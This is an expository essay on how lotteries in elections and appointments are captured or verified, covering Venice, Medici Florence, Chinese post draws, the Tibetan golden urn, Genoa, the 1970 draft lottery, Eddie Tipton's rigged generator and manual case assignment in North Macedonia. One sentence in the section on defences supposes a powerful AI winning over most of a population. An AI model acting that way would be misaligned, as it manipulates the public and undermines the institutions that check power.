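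Scholars have found less logic in the other numbers. The economist Marji Lines looked for a pattern and concluded that they reflected the whims of whoever drafted the scheme. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, connect the 25 votes required in the last round to a modern theorem. Under certain conditions on voters' preferences, requiring a majority of about 64% produces a unique winner and prevents voters from cycling endlessly among candidates. But 25 of 41 is 61%, and nobody in 1268 could have known the theorem. Mowbray and Gollmann offer a simpler guess, that the threshold was 25 because Venice had 24 founding families and a doge had to win over somebody else as well.

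### A model with two factions

Mowbray and Gollmann calculated how much the procedure helped or hindered a faction. They assume 480 electors in two factions, each with its own candidate, and that nobody changes sides. A faction with enough seats to meet the threshold fills the next college with as many of its own members as it can. If neither faction has enough, they divide the next college in proportion to their seats in the current one. In the last round, a majority of the forty-one decides. The model leaves out the rule about families.

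If both factions have at least 43 members, each faction's chance of winning depends only on how many of the first nine seats it holds. A faction with seven or more is certain to win, because it names all forty members of the next college and can keep control from there. In round seven it can fill 43 of the 45 places, which guarantees it at least nine of the eleven men drawn next.

A faction with three seats can still win. Its rivals have six, one short of the threshold, so the two sides share the forty places and the smaller faction gets 13 or 14 of them. Twelve of the forty are then drawn by lot. A little over a third of the time, the rivals get nine or more of the twelve and can control the election from then on. Otherwise the two sides bargain again, and the later draws give the smaller faction more chances to grow. Mowbray and Gollmann put its overall chance of winning from three seats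 at 0.1955.

The table applies their figures to a faction with 30% of a large electorate. The same kind of calculation as the capture formula gives the faction's chance of getting each number of seats.

| Seats among the nine | Chance of getting them | Chance of winning from there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 46.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.1955 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 17.2% | 0.3929 | 6.7% |
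| 5 | 7.4% | 0.6071 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0.8045 | 1.7% |
| 7 or more | 0.4% | 1 | 0.4% |

The contributions add up to about 19%, so a faction with 70% of the electors wins about 81% of the time. It would always win a simple majority vote of the whole electorate.

Mowbray and Gollmann count this as protection for minorities, but the arithmetic is the same if an outsider has bribed the 30%. He would win only about once in 280 elections if Venice instead drew the forty-one electors directly from a large Council and let them decide by majority. The Venetian procedure is easier for a minority to capture because it passes through a group of only nine, but this also makes it more resistant to an attacker who has already corrupted most of the electorate. He would need about 77% of the electorate to be 90% sure of winning, while just over half would guarantee a win in a simple majority vote.

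Almost all of the 19% comes from cases in which the faction had fewer than seven seats and had to bargain, so the figure depends on assuming that deadlocked factions share the places in proportion. If the smaller side in a deadlocked college of nine gave way to the larger, the faction's chance would fall to about 10%. Nobody knows how Venetian nobles divided the places in practice.

Bargaining would have been common. In the model, with 480 electors, the factions must negotiate in more than half of all elections once the smaller one has 138 members, about 29% of the total. The model's rules also favour broad coalitions. If a new doge divided a fixed sum among his supporters, the expected payment to each would be highest in a faction of 357, roughly three-quarters of the electorate. Under simple majority it would be highest in a faction of just over half, whose members would have no reason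 to admit anyone else.

Mowbray and Gollmann ran a second model to see how a compromise might emerge among many candidates. They gave every elector a random list of ten favourites and had each college choose the people whose lists were most like its own. They ran the election 10,000 times with the same lists, so that only the lots changed, and repeated the experiment with three sets of lists. One candidate won between 2,000 and 2,500 times in each experiment, even though the candidates' initial popularity differed only by chance.

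### Supermajorities and minorities

Molinari isolates the effect of the thresholds by studying a simpler procedure, in which a single draw picks a panel and the panel elects one of two candidates. She assumes that if neither side has enough votes, each wins with a probability equal to its share of the panel. For a panel of n that needs t votes, with p(x) as the chance that x members belong to the minority, the minority's chance of winning is

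P(win) = Σ p(x) · x/n, for x from n − t + 1 to t − 1, plus Σ p(x), for x from t to n

The first sum covers deadlocked panels and the second covers panels that the minority controls. On a panel of nine, a faction with 30% of a large assembly wins about 10% of the time under simple majority, 22% if seven votes are needed and 30% if the panel must be unanimous. Molinari proves that a higher threshold never lowers the minority's chance, and that this chance never exceeds its share of the assembly. With a higher threshold, the minority loses some outright victories, but a larger number of certain defeats become negotiations. Smaller panels also help small minorities, while for larger minorities the effect of panel size depends on the threshold.

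She also thinks that the lot makes bribery less tempting. If the whole assembly votes and a candidate needs four-fifths, a faction with 19% of the members can be ignored, but one with 21% can block the election and demand something in return. Buying a few votes near that threshold therefore greatly increases a faction's power. If a lottery comes first, each additional supporter raises the faction's chances only slightly.

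Her results depend on the election having to put somebody in office, so a minority that can block candidates also wins some of the time. When a panel approves or rejects a proposal, a deadlock usually leaves things as they are, so a high threshold gives a minority only a veto.

### The difficulty of calculating a manipulation

Lotteries might also protect an election by making it too difficult to work out how to cheat. *Lot-based Voting Rules* (Walsh and Xia, 2012) studies procedures in which a lottery picks some of the submitted votes and an ordinary voting rule decides the winner from them. A voter thinking of misstating his preferences has to consider all the samples the lottery might pick.

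Walsh and Xia prove that this problem is NP-hard for several voting rules, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. One example is the Borda count, in which a voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate below it. A single manipulator can quickly find his best vote under the ordinary Borda count, but finding it is NP-hard if a lottery comes first and the number of candidates is unlimited.

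This gives a real election only modest protection. The proofs concern the hardest cases, and typical ones may be easy. If there are few candidates and few manipulators, the time a computer needs to solve the problem grows manageably with the number of voters. A manipulator could also simulate thousands of draws and settle for a good estimate. Above all, the proofs assume that everyone fixes his vote before the lottery. Venetian electors voted after each draw, when they knew who the other electors were, and Walsh and Xia expect this to create more opportunities for manipulation.

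### Foscari and the trade in votes

The most famous suspected manipulation took place in the final round, after all the lots had been drawn. In 1423 the forty-one had to replace Doge Tommaso Mocenigo, who had warned on his deathbed against one of the candidates, Francesco Foscari. According to the biography *Francesco Foscari*, Mocenigo said that Foscari would drag the republic into one ruinous war after another. The favourite was an admiral, Pietro Loredan. Foscari received 17 votes in the ninth ballot and 26 in the tenth, one more than he needed.

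Mowbray and Gollmann repeat the claim that Foscari's supporters had arranged this by voting in the early ballots for a candidate nobody wanted, which enticed other electors to vote for Foscari, and then suddenly switching to Foscari. Perhaps the other electors had thought he was a harmless way to stop someone worse. He reigned for 34 years, longer than any other doge, until the nobles forced him to resign.

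At that time the electors probably still voted on the candidates one after another, and the first to reach 25 approvals won. An elector who approved an acceptable candidate therefore risked depriving a better one of his turn. Venice later had the electors vote on all the candidates at once, and Mowbray and Gollmann speculate that Loredan might have won under that rule. But Foscari's friends could still have hidden their strength under simultaneous voting, as long as an inconclusive ballot led to another one.

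Nobles could also trade votes without deceiving anyone. Molinari describes a long rivalry between the old noble houses, the Longhi, and the newer ones, the Curti. The Longhi often voted as a bloc in the Great Council and cooperated for years to gain control of the dogeship and other offices.

A lottery gives little protection against such an agreement. Someone who buys votes one at a time has to know whom to pay, but a bloc can agree in advance that any member chosen by lot will support its candidate. It can reward them later with votes for other posts, since they will all meet again in the Council. The supermajorities also made some trading unavoidable, because a college of nine that split five to four could not name anybody until the two sides made a deal.

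Venice punished campaigning for the dogeship as a crime against the state. Molinari says the precautions did not eliminate intrigue, but serious scandals were rare and came mainly during the republic's decline. The rarity of scandals is weak evidence of honesty, since a bargain that satisfied everyone involved would have left little trace.

From 1538, Da Mosto writes, a majority of the Great Council also had to approve each of the forty-one final electors. This could remove an obviously corrupt elector, but it also let a majority reject electors it disliked, which the lots had made difficult. In 1676 the Council refused to confirm the election of Giovanni Sagredo because of what Da Mosto calls *brogli*, a word that covers both fraud and intrigue.

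### The boy who drew the balls

Mowbray and Gollmann think the procedure was easiest to attack through the person who drew the lots. They say that a nobleman originally drew them, and that in 1328 Venice gave the job to a boy, the *balotino*, presumably because people realised a nobleman might not draw fairly. The chronicle in Fordham's collection describes a child drawing balls in 1268, so the law of 1328 may only have formalised an existing custom.

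On the day of the election, the youngest member of the doge's inner council prayed in St Mark's Basilica, then took the first boy he saw. If the meeting was left to chance, the boy belonged to no faction and nobody could have bribed him beforehand. But everyone knew where and when the councillor would look, so a faction could train a boy and send him there at the right moment.

According to the chronicle, the officials named each man before the boy reached into the hat, so he always knew whose ball he was drawing. The wax hid the parchment from sight, but with help from whoever prepared the balls, a trained boy could have cheated. If the winning balls were slightly heavier or rougher, he could have picked them out by touch for the right men. There is no record here of anyone trying this.

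Mowbray and Gollmann suggest that Venice should have had more than one nobleman choose the meeting place at the last minute, and let electors object to a boy who seemed biased. Athens had already used last-minute selection when it chose its ticket-hangers by lot just before they began work. A modern draw can combine random numbers from several independent sources, so that its fairness doesn't depend on any one person's honesty.

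### Did the procedure keep one family from holding on to power?

Of the 43 doges before 1268, seven came from the same family as the previous doge, and six of them succeeded their fathers. Only two of the 75 doges after 1268 came from the previous doge's family, and both succeeded their brothers.

But the new procedure probably did not cause the fall. Early doges could appoint a co-regent, who in effect became their successor, until Venice abolished the practice in the mid-eleventh century. Mowbray and Gollmann found that between then and 1268 no doge came from his predecessor's family. By this measure, the simpler elections of those two centuries did as well as the ten-round procedure that replaced them. Mowbray and Gollmann claim only that the new procedure may have kept the office from passing within families again.

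Counting only successive doges also misses a family that returns to office after a gap. For example, Lorenzo Tiepolo, the first doge elected under the rules of 1268, was the son of an earlier doge, Jacopo Tiepolo.

The 75 doges had only 44 surnames. Hundreds of families sat on the Great Council at one time or another, but 70 of the doges came from families that already had a seat in 1297, when Venice made it harder for new families to enter. More than a third came from thirteen of the 24 founding families. If every doge had been drawn at random from the 44 families that produced one, it is slightly more likely than not that a doge would have been succeeded by a relative at least twice. The record is therefore consistent with a limited group of families sharing the office without any one of them being able to keep it.

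Doges also served for less time after 1268, about seven years on average instead of eleven. One historian whom Mowbray and Gollmann cite thought the electors preferred old men because the post was for life. A rule that requires broad agreement may favour old candidates, since rival factions can more easily accept someone who will probably die soon.

Coggins and Perali argue that the voting rules contributed to Venice's centuries of political stability. Molinari complicates this by comparing Venice with Genoa, a similar maritime republic whose noble families belonged to rigid clans that found it hard to cooperate. More than once, Genoa had to bring in an outside authority to keep order. Molinari warns that where clans are bitterly hostile, a rule that keeps forcing them to negotiate could lead to serious strife. Venetian nobles may have been able to use such a demanding procedure because they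 already got along fairly well.

### Complexity as a show

The historian A. M. Wolfson, whom Uckelman and Uckelman quote, thought the main idea in 1268 was to make the election so complicated that corruption became impossible. Mowbray and Gollmann doubt that so much complication was necessary. They designed a version with seven rounds, in which the colleges alternate between nine and 45 members and every intermediate vote needs seven approvals out of nine. Each faction's chance of winning in this version is within a tenth of a percentage point of its chance in the original.

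They also found that each additional pair of rounds raises the smaller faction's chances, but by less each time, and that a twelve-round version would hardly differ from the ten-round one. The Venetians could not have calculated this, but they had long experience of filling committees by lots and votes, and may have learned by trial and error how many rounds were enough.

Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that the remaining complexity was "security theatre", the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They do not mean this as an insult, because going through a long and solemn procedure together let the nobles show one another that they took the choice seriously and would obey the winner. It also showed foreign merchants that Venice was unlikely to fall into the kind of civil war that had ruined other Italian cities. Victor Bers similarly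 interprets the Athenian allotment as a ritual.

The theory is plausible, but the seven-round version tests it only partly, because it models only two disciplined factions. The extra rounds also gave electors more time to change their minds or agree on a second choice, which the main model rules out. Venice used elaborate procedures for less ceremonial offices as well. From 1273 it elected magistrates by drawing forty men from the Great Council and then nine from the forty, and each magistrate needed the approval of six of the nine. It later added more rounds to those elections too.

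Some of the show certainly continued after the election, with several days of processions and parties. The ballot boy also kept appearing in public. A sixteenth-century engraving of the Palm Sunday parade shows him walking beside the Grand Chancellor in what seems to be a special costume.

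## Control of the pool

The first lottery in a Venetian election included every eligible man in the Great Council, so no committee decided which nobles could be drawn. Florence filled its highest offices by lot, but only from a list of citizens whom a commission had approved. From 1434 the Medici family and its allies controlled that list and dominated the city for sixty years while the drawings continued.

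A list-maker can skew the result even when the draw is honest. Suppose 2,000 citizens qualify for a council of nine, and 600 of them support one faction. The more of the other 1,400 the list-maker leaves out, the greater the faction's chance of a majority.

| Other citizens left off the list | Faction's share of the names | Chance of at least five seats of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | about 10% |
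| 800 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | about 73% |
| 1,250 | 80% | about 98% |

In all four rows, every name on the list has the same chance of being drawn, so someone who watched only the draw would find nothing wrong.

### How Florence filled its bags

Three bodies governed Florence. The Signoria, made up of the standard-bearer of justice and eight priors, served for two months. The twelve "Good Men" served for three months, and the sixteen standard-bearers of the city's militia companies served for four. Together, the three bodies had 150 places to fill each year. Florence began filling these offices by lot in 1328, and the procedure was stable from 1345. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps.

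The first was the scrutiny, usually held every five years. Neighbourhoods and guilds submitted lists of citizens, and a commission voted on each name, with a majority required for approval. The commission consisted of the 37 men then in office and 80 prominent citizens whom members of the government had selected. Everyone who voted on the incumbents' possible successors was therefore either an incumbent or chosen by one. A man the commission rejected could do little but wait for the next scrutiny.

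Officials then sorted the approved names into bags by office, neighbourhood and whether the citizen belonged to a major or a minor guild. Some of the leather bags survive. *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) shows a set from 1431 painted with the arms of the city's quarters, along with paper slips rolled up and tied for the drawing. The bags stayed locked in a chest in the sacristy of Santa Croce. When a term was about to end, officials carried the chest to the government palace and opened it in front of the Signoria, and a notary drew the names.

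A man whose name was drawn was "seen", but he was "seated" only if he was alive, in the city, old enough and free of tax debts, and if neither he nor a close relative had held office too recently. If he was passed over, the notary drew another name. Between 1393 and 1479 the notaries drew 34,546 names to fill 10,375 places, more than three for each. They also recorded why they passed men over, and Brown University's codes for these records include blindness, banishment and failure to practise one's guild trade.

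Historians including Gene Brucker and John Najemy think the draws were honest until at least the late 1420s. The records that Belloc and colleagues analysed fit this view, because until then the notaries drew members of the future Medici faction about as often as members of the families that would oppose it. Holding office also did not make men rich. Each extra term went with a rise of about one percentile in a man's wealth rank, but this link disappeared when Belloc and colleagues used only the part of his service that was due to chance.

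### How the Medici took over the list

The governing families had begun to narrow the pool long before the Medici. According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, officials called *accoppiatori* preselected candidates for some drawings as early as the 1340s. From about 1387 the city also kept a *borsellino*, a small bag of names of men whom the group in power trusted. Three of the eight priors were drawn from it, half of the six who came from the major guilds. The records show signs of this preselection. Notaries had to reject fewer names from the *borsellino* than from the ordinary bag before they found someone eligible, since the people filling it would have left out men who could not serve.

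Having three safe priors out of eight did not secure the government. In 1433 a Signoria that included allies of the Albizzi family banished Cosimo de' Medici, a banker whose loans were keeping the republic solvent. A year later the lot produced a Signoria that included several of Cosimo's friends. This Signoria called a general assembly, which set up a commission with special powers, and the commission recalled Cosimo and exiled Rinaldo degli Albizzi.

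The frequency of the drawings helps to explain this reversal. Florence drew a new Signoria six times a year, or thirty times in the five years between scrutinies. A faction with a 73% chance of a majority in each draw would expect to be outnumbered in about eight of those thirty governments, and one of them might be enough to ruin it. With a 98% chance, it would expect to be outnumbered in fewer than one. Frequent draws therefore make a slightly biased list much less useful to the list-maker, who needs to exclude nearly all his enemies.

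Before 1434, a new scrutiny did not cancel an old one, and the notary drew from the oldest bags first, so a faction that had just taken power still had to accept names its opponents had approved. After 1434 the Medici had entirely new bags made. Belloc and colleagues found the effect in the registers, which show a sharp fall in the number of men rejected because they had died.

The standard account of what followed is Nicolai Rubinstein's *The Government of Florence under the Medici*, on which Brown University and Belloc and colleagues draw. The *accoppiatori* were now loyal to the regime, and in many years they decided whose names went into the bags for the Signoria. At times they seem to have filled offices *a mano*, "by hand", which amounted to appointment. Brown University suspects this for the elections of October 1433 and October 1434, which are missing from the register of draws. If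 so, Cosimo's enemies used the method in 1433 and his friends used it in 1434.

The regime also included the names of men too young to serve. If the notary drew one of them, he could not take office, but the draw marked him as someone who might hold office later. This let the Medici reward many more families than they had seats for.

Cosimo rarely held office, and a count of the families sharing power would have shown little change. If anything, office was slightly less concentrated than before. In the thirty years after 1426, about a fifth of all seats went to 145 families that had held none in the previous thirty-four years. Many of these families were rich and had long resented paying taxes to a government that excluded them.

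The change appears only when families are grouped by allegiance. Belloc and colleagues tested whether each family's surname was drawn from the bags unusually often. Before 1427, three families of known allegiance were drawn unusually often, one on the Medici side and two on the other. In each of the two later periods, every such family belonged to the Medici network. Hundreds of tests will produce some false positives, but chance alone is unlikely to put them all on one side. However, the test cannot distinguish a stacked bag from a dishonest notary, and it relies on a list of allegiances as they stood in 1426.

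Under the Medici, each extra term in office was associated with a rise of about three percentiles in wealth by 1457 and four and a half by 1480. Members of the Medici faction began to receive higher interest than other citizens on their loans to the republic. Belloc and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the regime diverted between 2.75% and 10.6% of the city's direct taxes.

When there were enough names in the bags, the lot still kept the Medici from choosing which of their friends would serve in a given month, and the short terms stopped those friends from building a rival power base in office. Cosimo probably welcomed both. After Florence expelled his great-grandson Piero in 1494, the new regime created a Great Council of more than 3,000 men rather than try to repair the lottery. The council was open to anyone who had been drawn for high office or whose close relatives had, and from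 1495 it chose officials through electors.

### Who loads the tube

A lottery can also have a second pool, the posts to be filled. In imperial China any man could enter the civil service examinations, and those who passed the higher ones qualified for office. Officials at the Ministry of Personnel then decided which post each man received. Bó and Chen (2021), in *Designing Heaven's Will*, report that by the late sixteenth century people widely believed that factions and clans were exploiting this discretion. In 1594, under the Ming dynasty, the ministry began writing the vacant posts on sticks and putting them in tubes. Candidates drew in order of their degrees and examination results, each from a tube containing only the posts for which he was eligible.

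The examinations determined who was on the list of candidates, and no patron could promise a favoured candidate a particular county. But the ministry still filled the tubes from which posts were drawn, and there were soon reports of tampering with the contents. An official could have helped a friend without interfering with the draw, by keeping the best posts out of the tube until the friend's turn.

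The Qing dynasty, which took over in 1644, kept the lottery and had the Censorate, a body that monitored other officials, supervise it in public. Officials sealed the names of candidates and posts before the draw, and also chose the order of the candidates by lot. They held a separate draw for each type of job. New appointees still had to appear before the emperor, who could change their assignments at his discretion.

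Another rule barred a man from serving in his home province, where his relatives and friends could put pressure on him. This rule was easy to check, but it could leave posts empty. Suppose two candidates, one of them from Zhejiang, are waiting for two posts, one in Sichuan and one in Zhejiang. If the other candidate draws first and gets Sichuan, the only post left is one that the man from Zhejiang may not take. From 1824, candidates with a home province to avoid drew before the others, which solves the problem in this example. Over roughly this period, the average wait for a top graduate to become a county magistrate fell from about eight years to five and a half. Bó and Chen consider the fall compatible with the reform but do not claim that the reform caused it.

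The Qianlong emperor borrowed this lottery for a religious office. Tibetan Buddhists recognise some high-ranking lamas as reincarnations of their predecessors and search for each new one among young children. In 1792 the emperor learned that the Dalai Lama, the Panchen Lama and several other leading reincarnations were related to one another. The Asian Review of Books' review of Max Oidtmann's history *Forging the Golden Urn* quotes the emperor asking how they had all come to appear in noble households. He ordered that a draw from a golden urn should decide between candidates. According to the Weatherhead East Asian Institute, he later admitted taking the idea from the lots for provincial posts.

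A noble family could no longer count on getting its own child recognised, even if it had influence with the oracles who had guided such choices. But the Qing court also issued rules for finding and identifying candidates before the draw, so it had a say in which names reached the urn. The Geluk school, to which the Dalai Lama belongs, accepted these rules. In return, according to Reading Religion's review of the book, it was able to extend its religious authority in Mongolia and in Amdo, in the north-east of the Tibetan plateau.

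Oidtmann found one case in which the emperor's representatives in Lhasa rigged a draw. According to Ohio State University's *Forging the Golden Urn*, they wanted to exclude a boy whom the emperor considered unsuitable because his father was a local headman. Oidtmann thinks this case was exceptional. It suggests that the court did not fully control the pool, since otherwise its representatives could have kept the boy's name out of the urn.

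*Forging the Golden Urn* (2019), a review in the journal *Asian Ethnology*, mentions that the Chinese authorities revived the urn in 1995. They used it to install the eleventh Panchen Lama, although the Dalai Lama had already recognised a different boy that year. The authorities left that boy out of the draw, so even a fair draw could not have chosen him.

### Shortlists in Mexico and Italy

Mexico's constitution combines a shortlist, a vote and a lottery to choose the councillors who run national elections. A committee of seven picks five candidates for each vacancy. Party leaders in the lower house of Congress appoint three of the seven, and in 2023 the human rights commission and the transparency institute appointed two each. The house then chooses from the list by a two-thirds vote or, if it cannot agree, by lot.

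Mexico's Chamber of Deputies failed to agree in March 2023 and filled four seats on the electoral institute by lot, including its presidency. Opposition politicians complained that the committee that chose the finalists had favoured people close to the governing party, Morena. Applicants could challenge the committee's decisions before the electoral tribunal. The draw stopped the majority from picking its favourite among the five finalists for each seat, but this protects little if four of the five would suit the majority equally well.

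Mexico used lots differently in its first judicial elections, in 2025. Each branch of government had a committee to assess applicants, and the rules called for up to ten finalists for each Supreme Court seat and six for each lower judgeship. A public draw then cut these to three and two, respectively, for the ballot. The committees chose the finalists but not which of them would face the voters. Stone's objection to screening applies to this kind of shortlist, even if it is an honest attempt to secure competence.

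Electing the pool instead of having a committee choose it may not solve the problem. A proposed constitutional reform in Italy would introduce lotteries for the judiciary's self-governing bodies. Zei (2026), in *La ratio del sorteggio*, argues that drawing lots among people already elected defeats the purpose, which is to make existing factions irrelevant to the choice of members. If one faction wins every place on the list, everyone drawn from it will belong to that faction.

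### Genoa: everyone on the list

Problems can arise when nobody chooses the names in the pool, as they did in Genoa. For centuries the city's old noble families had fought with those that came to power later. In 1528 a new constitution declared both groups equally noble and entered them in a single register, which their sons joined automatically at eighteen. The constitution also assigned every family to one of 28 clans, the *alberghi*, most of which then contained both old and new nobles. Each year officials drew the 400 members of the Great Council by taking 14 or 15 names from each of 28 bags, one per clan.

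*Much ado about nothing* (Molinari, 2023) simulated these elections with the actual membership of the clans. The new nobles made up only slightly more than half of the register, but they were almost certain to get a majority on the Great Council. This follows from the capture formula, by which a faction with 55% of a large pool will win most of 400 seats more than 97% of the time. The council elected the doge and the governors by simple majority, so the new nobles could have shut the old ones out of the highest offices. The old nobles had some power only because many other decisions required a two-thirds majority.

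Grouping the names can also bias a draw. A faction of 60 might form a single group while a faction of 30 forms two groups of 15. If each group gets the same number of seats, the smaller faction receives two-thirds of them, and each of its members is four times as likely to be chosen as a member of the larger faction. Whoever draws the boundaries between groups can therefore favour a faction without removing anyone from the pool. In Genoa, however, grouping by clan slightly reduced the new nobles' advantage, though the new nobles still had a more than 90% chance of controlling the Great Council.

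The lottery prevented any one family from choosing the councillors, but it could not reconcile two factions of nearly equal size. Within a few years the nobles had agreed informally to alternate the office of doge between the factions. The few breaches of this agreement led to political turmoil. Genoa reduced the role of lots in 1547 and abolished the 28 clans in 1576.

### Defences and their costs

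The most direct defence is to include everyone who meets a simple condition, such as being an adult resident, without judging their suitability. Officials then have no lawful discretion over names. However, the pool will contain incompetent, unwilling and dishonest people in the same proportions as the population. Asking for volunteers would remove the unwilling but would skew the pool. A pool that includes everyone eligible also doesn't help against an attacker who has won over most of the population, as a powerful AI might.

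Automatic inclusion also gives anyone who wants to control the pool a reason to manipulate the register. Athens once distrusted its register enough to re-enrol every citizen. Florence required candidates to have paid their taxes, and before 1427 the most powerful families in each neighbourhood decided how much everyone owed. An official who can create a disqualifying debt can still remove someone from the pool. An organiser can reduce this danger by using a register that another body keeps for a different purpose and by fixing the cut-off date before anyone knows that a draw is coming.

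Publishing the list lets people check it, which works much better if inclusion is automatic. Every missing person is then an error that somebody has to explain, whereas a name missing from a vetted list could be one that the committee rejected. A small check can be enough. If an official has secretly deleted a share d of the eligible people, and an auditor looks up k eligible people drawn at random from an independent source, the chance of finding none missing is (1 − d)^k. With 5% of the names missing, a check of 60 people will find at least one gap about 95% of the time. In the example at the start of this section, a faction that wanted a 73% chance of a majority had to delete half of the eligible citizens, and a check of ten people would almost certainly expose that. An auditor must also pick names from the list and confirm that they belong to real, eligible people.

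Publishing the list also gives it to attackers, who can start bribing or threatening people, or look up their debts, months before the draw. A very large pool makes this harder, and so does a short interval between publication and the draw, but a short interval also gives people less time to find mistakes. An organiser could instead let each person check his or her own entry in advance and publish the complete list only after the draw. Outsiders would then find false entries too late to correct them, so they would need the power to annul the result.

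The remaining defence is to allow removals only for reasons written down beforehand, with a record of each one and a right of appeal. Without such limits, an official can use even a few vetoes to greatly improve the odds that a friend is drawn. If his friends make up 30% of the pool, the chance of drawing one for a particular seat is 30%. It rises to 51% if he may discard one name and draw again, and to 66% with two discards. Florence recorded its reasons for rejecting names, yet Belloc and colleagues cannot rule out that some rejections for tax arrears under the Medici were political. Checking eligibility before the draw is safer, because the official does not yet know which removals will matter, but he then has to check thousands of people instead of a few dozen.

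Under strict rules about removal, the lottery will sometimes seat a person who meets every written condition but whom everyone distrusts. A general clause against "unsuitable" members would exclude that person, but it would also restore the discretion the lottery was meant to remove. Appeals also take time, and a Florentine prior served for only two months. A body with such a short term needs to hear appeals before the draw or have substitutes ready, drawn at the same time and in a fixed order so that nobody can choose the replacement.

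## Rigging and verifying the draw

An honest list of names is little use if somebody can choose which names are drawn. A fair draw has to meet three conditions. Everyone in the pool must have the same chance of selection, or a chance that the organiser published in advance. The result must be unpredictable. People who distrust the organiser must be able to confirm afterwards that nobody chose the result.

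A draw can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A rota gives everybody the same number of turns, but anyone can work out who serves next month. An official who tosses coins alone in his office may be fair, but he cannot prove it. A draw can also easily become predictable by accident. American bankruptcy courts assign judges at random but also try to balance workloads, so a judge who already has many cases is less likely to get the next one. According to Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, hedge funds that understand this can time a filing to improve their chances of getting the judge they want.

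### The 1970 draft lottery

In December 1969 the United States government drew birthdays to decide the order in which it would draft young men during the Vietnam War. Officials put each of the 366 dates in a capsule, and men born on the first dates drawn were called up first. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, describes the preparations, relying on a newspaper account that the official in charge told him was basically correct. Officials put the January capsules in a box, added the February ones, and pushed the two groups together with a cardboard divider. They did the same with each later month, so the January capsules were mixed eleven times and the December capsules only once. A colonel shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs. Just before the drawing, officials poured the capsules into a bowl two feet deep. Nobody stirred them, and the people drawing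 mostly took capsules from the top.

Men born late in the year did badly because their birth dates tended to be drawn early. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, found a correlation of −0.226 between a date's place in the calendar and its place in the draw, where a fair lottery would give a correlation close to zero. Of the first 183 dates drawn, 109 came from the second half of the year and 74 from the first. A fair lottery would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 attempts. The government used a more complicated procedure for the next lottery, and of the first 182 dates drawn, 94 came from the first half of the year and 88 from the second.

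Officials had made a similar mistake in 1940. They emptied boxes of about a hundred capsules each, in roughly consecutive order, into a bowl that eventually held 9,000, and stirred the capsules with a wooden paddle that witnesses thought too small to reach deep enough. Fienberg reports that two Chicago academics, Walter Bartky and Samuel Stouffer, noticed that no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. The chance of this in a fair lottery is less than one in 10^41.

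Neither failure required anyone to cheat. The official who poured out the capsules in 1969 did not know which end of the box he had poured from, but someone who knew could have guessed which months would come out first.

A bias of this size would be very hard to detect in the selection of a panel. Statisticians could detect it in the draft lottery because the draw ranked all 366 dates. On a panel of 15, the favoured half of the pool would get about nine seats on average, but even a fair draw would give that half nine or more seats about 30% of the time. As Mowbray and Gollmann remark, mistakes in carrying out a randomised procedure can be harder to detect than mistakes in an ordinary election.

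### Eddie Tipton's winning numbers

A computer can easily mix names, but onlookers cannot see how. Eddie Tipton ran information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa non-profit that runs games for American states. According to Fortune (2015), 37 states and territories used the association's random-number generators. Tipton had written much of the software.

Sophos (2016), a computer security company, describes how Tipton rigged the lottery. Investigators found that one program file on a lottery machine differed from the version approved in an earlier security audit. The extra code took effect on three dates in the year, if the date fell on one of two weekdays and the draw took place after a certain time. Asecuritysite's *How A Geek Can Win in the Lottery* (2018) gives the weekdays as Wednesday and Saturday and the time as 8 p.m. When all these conditions were met, the numbers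 came from a formula whose results Tipton could predict. Otherwise the machine worked normally.

Six prizes linked to Tipton came from draws on 23 November or 29 December between 2005 and 2011. The largest was a $16.5 million jackpot on 29 December 2010. Reader's Digest's *This Man Rigged the Lottery Five Times Before He Got Caught* gives the odds of winning it honestly as one in 10,939,383.

Testing the machine's output would probably not have exposed him. A date falls on a Wednesday or Saturday in about two years out of seven, so three dates produce fewer than one rigged evening a year on average. An auditor who tested the machine on a random evening would have had less than one chance in 400 of picking a rigged one.

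Auditing the code did not help either, because Tipton added to it later. According to the news report *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say*, a forensic examination found code installed after the audit. Prosecutors had at first relied on circumstantial evidence, because the generators they wanted to examine had been erased or destroyed. The direct evidence came from a machine that Wisconsin authorities recovered, which had picked the numbers for a $2 million prize claimed by a friend of Tipton's.

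### A lottery that court staff could bypass

Someone who can skip the draw can control the selection without changing the software. Courts in North Macedonia use a computer system called ACCMIS, which is supposed to distribute cases among judges automatically. Prosecutors charged Vladimir Panchevski, a former president of the criminal court in Skopje, with bypassing it. According to the news site Meta.mk, they alleged that he had ordered clerks to assign certain cases by hand, outside the usual time for receiving cases, and had told them which judges to choose.

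The prosecution counted at least 40 such cases between 2013 and 2016, most of them brought by the office that prosecutes organised crime and corruption. A court sentenced Panchevski to three and a half years in prison, Meta.mk reported. He called the trial politically motivated, according to Republika, an outlet that strongly opposed the government of the time. He went to prison in February 2022, to serve two and a half years according to Civil Today's *Former President of Criminal Court Pancevski starts serving prison sentence* (2022). Less than two weeks later, the Supreme Court overturned the verdict and ordered a retrial, MIA's *Criminal Court ex-president Vladimir Panchevski to be released from prison* (2022) reported.

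There is evidence, independent of that verdict, that the court bypassed the system. According to Meta.mk, inspectors from North Macedonia's justice ministry found that court staff had assigned cases manually instead of using the automatic module, and had changed the annual plan for allocating cases ten times in two years. However, the ministry belonged to the government that Panchevski had criticised. The ministry's inspections for 2024 recorded no manual allocation.

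A case assigned by hand looks like one assigned at random, since both end up with a judge's name on the file. Inspectors can tell them apart if the court must keep the random number used for each assignment. A missing number would then be evidence that someone had skipped the draw.

### How to draw a number that nobody controls

Three parties who distrust one another can produce a random number together by a method cryptographers call a commit-and-reveal draw. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 people, numbered from 0 to 999. Each party picks a number in that range and seals it in an envelope. When all three envelopes are on the table, the parties open them and add up the numbers. They divide the sum by 1,000 and keep the remainder (the sum modulo 1,000). If the numbers are 412, 905 and 77, the sum is 1,394, so person 394 wins the place.

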